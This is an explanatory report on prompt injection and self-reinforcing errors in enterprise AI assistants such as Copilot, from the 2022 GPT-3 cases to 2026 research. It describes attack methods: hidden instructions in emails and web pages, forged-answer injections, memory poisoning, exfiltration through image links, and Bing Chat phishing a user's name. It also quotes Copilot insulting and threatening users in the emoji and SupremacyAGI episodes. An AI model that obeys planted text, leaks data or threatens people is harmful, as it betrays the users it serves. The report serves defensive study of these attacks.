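# Prompt injection and unintended output in enterprise AI assistants

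## What an enterprise assistant reads, and when it reads its own output

An enterprise assistant, or copilot, is a language model connected to a company's mail, files, chats and tools that answers questions and carries out tasks for employees. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, is one example. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that makes the model follow an instruction its operator or user did not intend it to follow. The text may come from the user or from a stranger's email that the assistant retrieves. An assistant can also misread its own output, mistaking an earlier answer for an instruction or an ordinary sentence for a harmful one. Both problems arise from how a language model processes text.

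### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, P(next token | all tokens so far). The software around the model picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. From the second run on, the text includes tokens the model has produced, so in a narrow sense a model reads its own output all the time.

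Developers train these models further to follow requests in plain language, so an employee can type a question instead of writing a program. This training does not limit the model to following the employee's requests. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that his intended readers, security staff, already knew. A programmer can send a database its command and its data separately, and the database engine will then never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

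A model's context is all the text it reads before it writes the next word. The context window is the maximum size of that context. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, input, output and the model's reasoning all count toward this same limit.

### How the assistant assembles the context

An employee's question to Copilot is a small part of what the model reads. According to Microsoft's description of the architecture, Copilot first searches Microsoft Graph, the service that gives programs access to a company's mail, files and chats. It then adds what it finds to the question and sends the combined prompt to the model. The search is called retrieval, and Microsoft uses the term "grounding" for tying the answer to the material found. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, files, chats, meetings, projects, web pages and anything the employee attaches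 as sources. For employees with the add-on licence, access to work data is on by default.

Copilot can retrieve only what the employee has permission to open. This keeps one person's assistant out of another person's files, but it doesn't restrict who wrote the text. Anyone who can email the employee can add text that Copilot may retrieve.

The operator's standing instructions usually come first in the context and set the tone, the limits and the list of tools. Results from tools, such as a calendar lookup, enter the context as they arrive. Memory is text that the assistant keeps from one conversation and adds to the context of later ones. Microsoft's guide for administrators describes three kinds: memories the employee has saved, details Copilot has inferred from past chats, and custom instructions. All three are stored in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox. Deleting a chat does not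 delete the saved memories from it, so a sentence can remain in memory after the conversation that would explain its origin has been deleted.

Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes checks that run when the assistant saves something to memory. Classifiers look for injected instructions and remove them, and a further check compares an explicit request to save something with what the user wanted. The article also says that Copilot records memory updates in the organisation's audit logs. But the administrators' guide, which covers a preview version, says that memory actions leave no entries in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. The two probably describe different stages of the product, but an administrator would want to check which applies.

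Last, the assistant reads the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the usual arrangement, in which the model's service keeps nothing between requests by default, so the application sends the full history each time, including the model's earlier answers. OpenAI offers to store the conversation for the developer, but the model still rereads the history each turn, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input.

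### Role tags and privilege

A role tag marks a stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Microsoft's architecture description does not give Copilot's format, but OpenAI has published the format for its gpt-oss models, called harmony. Each harmony message opens with a start marker and the name of a role. Another marker shows where the content begins, and an end marker closes the message.

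Harmony has five roles, ranked from highest to lowest priority when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. A role's place in this ranking is called its privilege. The developer role holds what most people call the system prompt. Developers train models to follow the instruction hierarchy, the general rule that system text outranks user text and that text from tools should be treated as information rather than as instructions.

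*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains what each tag means. A user tag marks outside text that needs a reply and may be hostile. An assistant tag marks the model's own output, which it should trust and continue. A separate tag marks the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes for itself before it answers, and the model should act on its conclusions. A tool tag marks outside material that the model may use, but it should never follow instructions in that material.

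The tags are part of the text. In harmony, each tag is a token with its own number in the vocabulary, and it sits in the same sequence as the words around it. Because these tokens are reserved, a careful application can keep an outsider from inserting a genuine one. But the model learned what the tags mean in training, just as it learned what words mean, and Ye and colleagues report that a passage's style can outweigh its tag. The model also generates some of the tags itself, as when gpt-oss finishes its reasoning and produces the tokens that close it and open the final answer.

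For everything else, the application decides which tag to attach. OpenAI (2024) stated in an early version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, that the application always sets the role. A tag is therefore only as reliable as the software that attached it. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", its model, and that they may write such messages themselves. Developers do this legitimately to supply examples, but it means that an assistant tag does not prove that the model wrote what follows.

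In Microsoft's account of indirect injection, the application combines outside text with the user's request and sends them together. The 2024 Model Spec likewise described the user role as partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Under such an arrangement, a retrieved email from a stranger can carry the user tag, two ranks above where the harmony format places tool output.

### Two turns about one email

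Suppose a furniture supplier emails Dana, an office manager, to say that forty chairs will arrive on 10 March instead of 3 March and to ask her to keep the loading bay free. Dana asks her assistant to summarise the email. The assistant replies that the delivery has moved to 10 March and that the supplier needs the loading bay. Dana then asks what she has to arrange before that date. The table lists the pieces of the context in order and shows what the model does with each one at each turn.

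| Piece of text | Role tag | Who wrote the words | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | System or developer | The operator | Reads | Reads again |
| Saved memory that Dana likes short answers | Depends on the product | The assistant, after an earlier chat | Reads | Reads again |
| Request for a summary | User | Dana | Reads | Reads again |
| The supplier's email | Tool, or user if joined to the request | The supplier | Reads | Reads again, if the application keeps it |
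| The summary | Assistant | The model | **Writes** | **Reads as input** |
| Follow-up question | User | Dana | Not yet there | Reads |
| Second answer | Assistant | The model | Not yet there | Writes |

The summary the model wrote in the first turn becomes part of its input in the second. Normally this is what Dana wants, because her second question makes little sense without the first answer. But it also means that mistakes carry over, even when no attacker is involved. If the model had wrongly written 11 March, and the application had not kept the email, the second answer would be based on the wrong date and nothing in the context would correct it.

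Under OpenAI's harmony guide, developers should keep the final answer for the next turn and generally drop the chain of thought behind it. If the model called a tool partway through its reasoning, however, they should return that reasoning with the tool's result so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Before storing a final answer, they should also replace the special marker that ended it with the ordinary end-of-message marker, which gives it the same form as any other message in the history.

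### Where the answer goes next

The model's output can go to places other than the next turn. Microsoft's training material describes a post-processing stage in which Copilot searches Microsoft Graph again, runs safety and compliance checks, and generates commands for the application.

The program then renders the model's remaining text, turning it into a formatted page on the screen. If the answer contains a reference to an image, the browser requests the picture from the server named in the image's address, and any data written into the address is sent with the request. Microsoft lists this among the known routes for exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who has no right to it. The user doesn't have to click anything. A link can carry data in the same way, but only if the user follows it.

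Dana may also paste the summary into a report and save it. The report is then a company file that a later search can retrieve for her or any colleague with access to it, perhaps with nothing to show that a model wrote part of it. Memory can return the assistant's output to it more directly, because saved memories "become part of the context", according to Microsoft's help page. That page describes Copilot asking the employee before it saves something that seems important, but Microsoft elsewhere describes automatic saving. Asking gives the employee a chance to notice a sentence that does not belong.

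Some output is a request to a tool. In harmony, the model writes the tool's name and the details of the request as text, then stops. The application runs the tool and puts the result into the context, where the model reads it and continues. Microsoft requires a person to start or approve actions that could send content out of the company, such as sending an email. Output can also go to another agent, a model that uses its own tools to work through a task in several steps. The second agent receives the words and whatever tag its own application attaches to them, but it may have no record that the first agent took them from an email.

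### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, which Microsoft calls a user prompt injection attack (UPIA), the attacker is the user and types the instruction. In indirect injection, or a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA), the attacker plants the instruction in material that the assistant will read while working for somebody else. David C gives an example of indirect injection in which a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV that tells the system to approve him, and the model may act on it even though he has no access to the system.

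The attacker is whoever wrote the injected text, however it reaches the assistant. If Dana pastes a stranger's injection into her own request, it arrives tagged as her input, but the stranger is still the attacker and Dana the victim. The injection doesn't need any technical disguise. Microsoft points out that a plain text file can carry one, as can images and audio if the model accepts them.

Indirect injection is the greater worry for a company because the assistant works with the employee's permissions. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with few rights gets it to use its greater rights on their behalf, and David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies. The attacker can reach only data that the employee can, but for a manager with years of correspondence, that limit may not help much. Not every successful injection does damage. Any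 text in the context can sway the answer, and Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only where it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend.

### Three ways an assistant's own output can mislead it

Direct and indirect injection differ in where the attacker's words enter the context. An assistant can also be misled by text in its context that it wrote or appears to have written. The published cases fall into three groups, according to who wrote the misleading words. These groups and their names are this report's own, not an established taxonomy.

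A copied instruction is an attacker's instruction that the assistant repeats in its output and later reads back as input. Suppose the supplier's email had contained a line addressed to AI assistants, and the summary had repeated it. At the second turn, that line would appear under the assistant tag. Harmony ranks assistant text one level above tool text, which is the lowest, so the line would have moved up a level. It would also be part of the text that a model has learned to trust and continue. If the line had been saved to a memory or a shared file instead, it could reappear weeks later in an unrelated conversation.

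With imitated output, the attacker writes text that resembles the assistant's own answer or reasoning and plants it where the assistant will read it. For example, an email might contain a paragraph that reads like a model thinking through a request and concluding that it should comply. The application correctly tags the paragraph as outside material, but the attack works if the model still continues from that conclusion as if it were its own.

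Output declared harmful is ordinary output, with no hidden command or forgery, that a prompt has led the assistant or a filter to regard as a harmful act or instruction. For example, Dana might tell the assistant that dates written in figures cause her real distress, and the assistant might then write "10 March" out of habit. The context now contains a warning followed by the assistant doing what the warning describes. The model must continue that text one token at a time, and an apology is only one plausible continuation. Filters outside the model can make a similar mistake. Copilot's classifiers check both prompts and generated responses for harmful content, and a classifier that considers a sentence in context may flag a harmless one because of what the prompt said about it.

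A single attack can combine these. A planted paragraph may imitate the assistant's reasoning and contain an instruction that the assistant copies into its summary. The distinction still matters in practice because the remedies differ. Tracking where each sentence first came from would help with a copied instruction, but not with Dana's date, which the model wrote itself and was harmless from the start.

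## 2022 to 2023: Instructions hidden in the text an assistant reads

Prompt injection got its name before most companies had connected a language model to their email. In September 2022, developers were building small programs on GPT-3, a model OpenAI had released two years earlier that other software could call over the internet. A typical program joined a fixed instruction, such as a request to translate English into French, to whatever the user typed and sent both to the model as one string of text.

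On 11 September 2022 the data researcher Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter of user input overriding a developer's instructions to GPT-3. In one, he gave a translation program a sentence telling the model to disregard its directions and print a taunt, and it did. A day later the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He also showed that a similar input made the model print the developer's instructions.

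Preamble, an AI safety startup, found the problem before Goodside did. Its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Its team then described the weakness in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), a paper dated 5 September. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), an outside account, gives the same order of events. Credit for the name is a little less settled. Willison (2025), in *Why AI systems might never be secure*, quotes an article in The Economist that says he "and others" coined it independently.

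Remoteli.io, a jobs site, ran a GPT-3 bot that answered tweets about remote work. On 15 September, Twitter users found they could make it follow instructions in their tweets. One user got it to accuse a US senator of being a serial killer. According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered "prompt injection" hack* (2022), hundreds of people joined in before the bot shut down.

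Two months later, in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured how often such attacks succeed. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and tried to make GPT-3 print a phrase of the attacker's choosing. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, was 58.6% on the newest version of the model, 30.5% on the version before it and 13.8% on the smallest. Getting the model to reveal the application's instructions was harder, with a success rate of 23.6% using the best wording. A plausible explanation for the differences between versions is that a model that follows instructions better also follows the attacker's better, but results from five versions of one model can't establish that as a rule.

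### The first attempts at a cure

Goodside tried a firmer prompt, which warned the model that the text might contain directions meant to trick it and told it not to follow them, but the attack still worked. He then put the user's text in quotation marks, using a strict data-exchange format, and GPT-3 translated the hostile sentence instead of obeying it. Brian Mastenbrook got past the quotation marks with input that contained what looked like a finished translation, followed by directions for the next one. This was arguably an early case of imitated output, since the model continued from a forged answer.

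Quotation marks and other delimiters do not reliably separate instructions from data because the model processes them as more text. They make the model more likely to treat the enclosed text as data but do not guarantee it, and an attacker can type them too. Perez and Ribeiro found that adding a row of separator characters to an attack raised its success rate from 43.6% to as much as 58.6%.

Willison wanted a stronger defense, in which the model would receive the instruction and the data as separate parameters and treat them differently. OpenAI already had a GPT-3 model for editing text that accepted an instruction and an input separately, but a reader pointed out that injections in the input still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought that separate parameters would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the existing architecture. Most model providers later added a system prompt,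 which resembles the instruction parameter he wanted. In August 2024 he noted that system prompts were not fully reliable either.

Other people proposed filters, including a second language model that would check the input or output for signs of an attack. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, Willison (2022) gave two objections. The detector is itself a model reading hostile text, and Marco Buono had already written an injection that told the detector to report nothing wrong. A filter also blocks innocent material, so a translation service that used one might refuse an article about prompt injection. Willison set a strict standard, arguing that if a defence works 99% of the time, attackers will find the remaining 1%. That standard is fair where an attacker can try repeatedly and has much to gain. He accepted that 95% might be enough for some applications.

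Willison was also troubled that there was no way to prove a defence works. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), he observed that no number of tests can rule out an attack phrased in a way nobody thought of, and that developers have to start testing again when they move to a new version of the model.

### When a third party writes the instruction

These early cases were all direct injection, and the usual damage was embarrassment. Willison told Ars Technica that an injection probably doesn't matter if only the user sees the output, but that no longer holds once the assistant reads text from strangers, because the user can then be the victim.

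Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) worked out this second case in *Not what you've signed up for* and named it indirect injection. The attacker plants text in a web page, a public code library or an email and waits for the victim to ask the assistant an ordinary question. The attacker might also trick the victim into copying the text into a chat. A short injection can make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so the text in the original document needn't be conspicuous. The target may be a single email recipient or everyone who searches for a topic.

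The team tested this on chat applications they built on OpenAI models, including GPT-4, and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. Their own applications had tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, consulting an address book and storing notes. Every tool returned prepared content, so nothing could reach a real person. Bing Chat could run in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and read the page on the screen, so the researchers put their instructions in invisible comments on pages stored on their own computers.

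Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into six kinds and demonstrated each of them.

| Harm | What the researchers got the assistant to do | System |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Coax the user's name out of a conversation and place it in a link | Bing Chat and a test application |
| Fraud | Announce a prize that the user could claim only by verifying an account | Bing Chat |
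| Malware | Recommend harmful links; email the injection to the user's contacts | Bing Chat for the links, a test application for the email |
| Intrusion | Fetch fresh orders from the attacker's server; store the injection in memory | Test applications |
| Manipulated content | Summarise sources wrongly, hide a newspaper, deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
| Loss of availability | Time out, or search for corrupted words and find nothing useful | Bing Chat |

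In the first of these demonstrations, a researcher posing as a user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about his plans, his job and whether he wrote under his real name. Once it had a name, it offered him a link to an exclusive website with a code made from that name. The planted text had set the goal and told the model not to arouse suspicion. The model generated the conversation itself, so an attacker didn't need to script the fraud.

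The memory test is directly relevant to assistants that read their own output. An injection led the model to save part of the attacker's text in its notes. The researchers then reset the application, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes on the last conversation, when the injection took effect again. This is an early example of a copied instruction, because the attacker's words came back through text the assistant had saved. The payload was harmless (it made the model talk like a pirate), but the researchers pointed out that it could have been something else.

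In the Einstein test, Bing Chat misdescribed an article that it summarised correctly without the planted text. The researchers could not tell whether the planted text alone caused the mistake or whether the model's earlier false answers also contributed. They suggested in a footnote that the model "might be re-poisoning itself by its already-generated output", but ran no experiment to separate the two causes.

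At the time, Bing Chat's filters ended a session when a user typed a known kind of forbidden prompt, but the attacks showed that the same prompt worked when it arrived through a web page. In most cases, the injection then affected answers for the rest of the session. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were less effective. An instruction in a code library could influence its suggestions, but the effect was much weaker inside larger programs.

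Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible in a product already on the market and took little skill, since many of their prompts worked on the first attempt. They reported no success rates, because the outcome depends on what the user asks and how the conversation develops, and they left that work to others. They also did not study whether real people would believe the assistant. For ethical reasons, they planted nothing on the public web, so they did not show an injection reaching a stranger from a live site through Bing's search index. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot. They reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft before publishing.

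### Why planted text works

The demonstrations all work because the model follows instructions in ordinary language, which can appear in any text, and reads trusted and untrusted text in one context. It has to infer from wording and position which sentences to act on. It is usually right, but an attacker can write text that makes a mistake more likely.

The supplier's email to Dana shows why the inference is necessary. The supplier asks her to keep the loading bay free. A good summary has to include this instruction, so the application can't delete every instruction from incoming mail. The assistant should report the request to Dana without acting on it. If Dana had told the assistant to arrange whatever the supplier needed, acting on the request would have been right. What the assistant should do with the same sentence therefore depends on what Dana wants.

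Role tags help a model distinguish instructions from data, but they don't force it to. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine leading models and found none with a dedicated mechanism for doing so. Placing instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message did not reliably separate them. Neither rewording the prompts nor further training produced a model that kept the two apart and remained useful.

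### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a staff directory looks up a telephone number by inserting a name into a command:

`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = 'Dana'`

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. If somebody searches for O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the name after the O, and the database reads the rest as part of the command, which only causes an error. An attacker would follow the apostrophe with text that forms a valid command. In Willison's example, that command deletes the whole table of users.

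A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately:

`SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = ?`

The database now treats any value supplied for the placeholder as a name to look up. It handles O'Brien correctly, and if the value contains an entire SQL command, it searches for that text as a name and finds no match. The programmer doesn't have to recognise an attack, because no value can change the structure of the programmer's command.

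A developer might try to write the same thing for Dana's assistant, with "Summarise this email" as the command and a placeholder for the email. But the application has to fill the placeholder before the model runs, and the model reads the result as one sequence of tokens. While the database only compares a name with other names, the model has to interpret the email to summarise it, and it does this by the same process it uses to interpret Dana's request. There is also no faulty character to correct. Glyph, a programmer whom Willison quotes, observed that SQL injection exploits syntax errors and that prompts have no formal syntax.

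Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that the developer joins trusted instructions to untrusted text, but the comparison misleads when it suggests that a similar fix is available. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has become more pessimistic about finding one. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the centre suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". In the centre's December 2025 article, David C calls the comparison dangerous because security staff who accept it may expect a complete fix. He advises them to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every precaution, to distrust any product that claims to stop it, and to avoid using a language model where they cannot tolerate that risk. He considers blocking known phrases a poor defence because an attacker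 can rephrase without limit. He puts more trust in ordinary software that limits what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. Researchers had published several designs for this approach earlier in 2025.

He still sees one similarity to SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into websites without protecting them. He fears that companies are now adding language models to their applications in the same way.

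### Whether a model could learn the separation

Some researchers think the distinction between instructions and data can be built into the model. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In an ordinary model, a given token gets the same embedding whether it comes from the operator or from a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual embedding for tokens in the instructions but applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of tokens in the data. The rotation takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Each token is therefore marked as instruction or data from the first layer onward, and an outsider can't change that by typing a delimiter.

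Zverev and colleagues applied the change to Qwen, Llama and Mistral models of modest size and trained them on ordinary examples of instructions and inputs that contained no attacks. They measured separation by testing whether a model carried out an unrelated request placed among the instructions and ignored the same request placed in the data. Scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of models that had only special markers and an explanatory prompt. Resistance to attack improved less evenly. On one standard set of indirect injections in text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, while on another it fell only from 45% to 36%.

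These results count against the most pessimistic view, that a language model cannot internally distinguish instructions from data. But the method is weaker than a parameterised query, because the rotation only marks which tokens are data. The model still has to learn from training how to treat them, so some attacks get through. The method also relies on the application to label each token correctly. Zverev and colleagues tested resistance to attack only in single exchanges, so it remains unclear how an application should label the assistant's own summary of a stranger's email when the model reads it again at the next turn.

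## February 2024: The emoji request that made Copilot threaten its users

In late February 2024, people began posting conversations in which Copilot, Microsoft's general chat assistant, insulted and threatened them. Many had sent it versions of a request circulating on Reddit. In it, the user claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and to have seizures when they saw an emoji, and asked Copilot not to use any. Unlike in the injections of 2022 and 2023, the user did not tell the model to ignore its instructions, and they asked for nothing dangerous.

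*Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes one exchange in which Copilot used an emoji after being asked not to, apologised for the accident and then did it three more times before writing, "I don't care if you live or die." The transcript posted on Reddit shows that all of this happened within one reply. Copilot began by promising to avoid emojis, but nearly every paragraph ended with another one. Its apologies became more frantic with each slip, until it wrote that it was only joking, that nobody could control it and that the user was its slave. Digital Trends' *‘Take this as a threat’* reports that its writer assumed such posts were fake until he tried the request and got similar replies.

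Other users told Copilot that its name was now SupremacyAGI and that the law required people to worship it. In a conversation quoted in The Daily Dot's *‘I can unleash my army of cyborgs’*, a user declined, and Copilot cited an invented "Supremacy Act of 2024" and threatened to send drones and robots after the user. Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's evil twin SupremacyAGI* quotes the same threat from a post dated 27 February.

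### Microsoft's response

Microsoft told the news site Futurism that the behaviour was "an exploit, not a feature", and that it had added precautions and was investigating. According to TweakTown's *Microsoft says its Copilot AI was exploited into demanding humans worship it*, Futurism had asked about the SupremacyAGI replies, though the Daily Dot presents the statement as a response to the whole uproar.

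Davalos and Bass quote a longer statement that Microsoft gave Bloomberg after looking at examples from social media. The company had strengthened its safety filters, and it attributed the behaviour to a small number of prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, disputed this. When he asked Copilot whether he should end his life, it first encouraged him to live, then suggested that he might have nothing to live for. He told Bloomberg there was nothing sneaky about how he had done it.

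Microsoft does not appear to have published a technical analysis of either prompt. In its statements to the press, it attributed the behaviour to users' prompts but did not explain why the prompts worked.

Both prompts were direct injection, because the user typed them. The SupremacyAGI prompt clearly fits the definition, since the model acted on a false premise against its operator's intentions. The emoji request is less typical because the model failed to do what the text asked. The prompt itself declared the output harmful, and an emoji would injure someone only if the user's claim were true. The reports all concern the general Copilot chat, formerly Bing Chat, and none shows Microsoft 365 Copilot behaving this way.

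The published transcripts are also a poor guide to how often the prompts worked, since people shared the most striking replies and had little reason to post polite ones. When a reporter tried the worship prompt for IBTimes UK's *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells*, Copilot answered that no worship was necessary and added a smiling emoji. The Digital Trends reporter tried the emoji request 20 or more times, and some attempts produced nothing unusual. He acknowledged that he and many of the Reddit users were trying to break Copilot. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses*, an entry in an AI incident database, lists psychological distress to users as a harm that occurred. But the OECD labels the entry's text as AI-generated, and the press reports do not identify anyone the replies injured.

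### A hypothesis about the cause

One unconfirmed explanation fits the transcripts well. It begins with the user telling the assistant that something it habitually does is harmful. The Digital Trends reporter was using Copilot's Creative mode, which had an informal style and used a lot of emojis, so the reporter was asking the model to suppress something it did in most conversations.

The habit then persists because a request makes an emoji less likely but not impossible. Suppose, with invented figures, that each sentence still has a 0.3 probability of carrying an emoji, whatever the other sentences contain. An eight-sentence reply would have a 0.7⁸, or about 6%, chance of containing no emoji, so about 94% of such replies would break the rule. Even with a probability of only 0.05 per sentence, about a third would contain an emoji. The Reddit user's request also contained several emojis, which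 may have made further emojis more likely.

The slip then enters the context, as Dana's date did in the earlier example, so the model has to continue from a reply that has apparently caused the injury.

In the last step, the model continues the text as a speaker who has done harm would. After the first emoji, an apology is a likely continuation, because people who hurt someone by accident usually apologise. But the tendency that produced the first emoji can produce another after the apology. By the third or fourth, the text reads more like the words of someone doing it on purpose, and such people are often cruel in fiction and online arguments. In the Reddit transcript, the user had written that three emojis would be fatal. Copilot's reply counted a third emoji, begged the user not to die, and in the next line claimed to be joking. This explanation does not require the model to have been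 hostile before the first emoji.

The tests at Digital Trends offer some support for this. The reply deteriorated whenever Copilot ended its first paragraph with an emoji. When it avoided emojis, it closed the conversation and asked the reporter to start a new topic. It also coped well with his instructions to avoid commas or to answer only in exclamation points. When one version of the request mentioned "great distress" instead of PTSD, Copilot still used emojis but only apologised. This suggests that the deterioration depends on the severity of the claimed injury as well as the use of an emoji.

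But these were informal attempts by one reporter, who did not say how many ended each way. He suspected that the serious subject was partly responsible, and his tests cannot rule that out. A proper experiment would give the model the same request many times, with and without an emoji already in its reply, and compare what followed. Nobody seems to have published one for Copilot, but researchers have run similar experiments with other kinds of mistakes.

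The hypothesis does not apply to SupremacyAGI in the same way, because the user gave the model a domineering character to play from the start and no slip was necessary.

### Models that read their own mistakes

Before the emoji request appeared, researchers had already suggested that a model's errors lead to further errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, asking whether a number was prime, whether a US senator met two conditions, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually answered yes or no in the first token and then explained the answer.

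In one case, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 was not prime and supported this with a false multiplication, 13 × 745. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. Across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of the false claims in its own explanations, and GPT-4 87%. The models could therefore reject most of these claims, but they made them anyway after committing to a wrong answer.

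When Zhang and colleagues told the models to reason before answering, accuracy improved considerably. But an early error in the reasoning could still lead to others, and most of the remaining wrong answers contained a claim that the model could reject when asked about it separately. The study is good evidence that the models contradict themselves but weaker evidence of why, because checking one factor is easier than deciding whether a number is prime, and the researchers never compared the same explanation after a right and a wrong first answer.

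Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did control the earlier answers. They gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, they gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in the main comparison, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

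In the experiment, accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the decline was faster than a constant error rate would produce. If each step succeeded independently with the same probability p, the chance of t correct steps would be pᵗ, the same calculation as for the emojis. A model could then complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. At 99% accuracy per step, it would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps.

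To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A model still got credit if it correctly added the new number to a wrong total. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn, which shows that the length of the context alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers called self-conditioning.

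Larger models handled the length better. Those with more than 200 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A history of wrong answers is also a set of examples, and another wrong answer is a plausible continuation.

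Self-conditioning would make the emoji problem worse than the first calculation implies. With a constant probability of 0.3 per sentence, an eight-sentence reply has about a 45% chance of having emojis in at least three sentences. If the first slip raised the probability for every later sentence to 0.6, also an invented figure, that chance would rise to about 78%.

Later work found related effects outside arithmetic. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined the factual claims in long answers from Qwen3 models and compared two probabilities:

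P(next claim unsupported | last claim unsupported) ÷ P(next claim unsupported | last claim supported)

A ratio of 1 would mean that one unsupported claim did not predict the next. The ratio rose from 1.28 in the smallest model to 2.85 in the largest. Because some topics are harder than others, the researchers repeated the analysis on only the answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. The ratios were then 1.08 and 1.71, respectively. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), mistakes in the context reduced the performance of strong models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding.

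Accuracy also depends on the task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models that only had to add 1 to a written counter kept an accurate count where the running total in Sinha and colleagues' task became inaccurate.

### Whether reasoning removes the effect

Sinha and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where they write a chain of thought before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. The application also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn more independently, and its reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers.

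Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking them to check their earlier work gave mixed results. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped. This works for a running total, where the latest turn contains everything the model needs, but an assistant often needs older parts of the conversation.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that reasoning gave less protection when a model had to examine the mistake. They showed 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions and told them to check each before writing a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The table gives results for 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

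| Model | Accuracy with no earlier solution | Accuracy after one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The frontier models lost much less than the smaller open model, and on some of the other problem sets they lost nothing. The failed solutions came from a few open models, so most of the tested models were reading another model's mistakes, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier result. A model adding up numbers could ignore its past answers, but Cheng and colleagues required their models to read the wrong solution closely.

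They also tried telling the models that the solution was wrong. Performance still fell on most tasks, and in a number puzzle the new attempts continued to resemble the failed one. Similarly, Copilot's apologies label the emoji as a mistake but leave it in the context and add more text about emojis.

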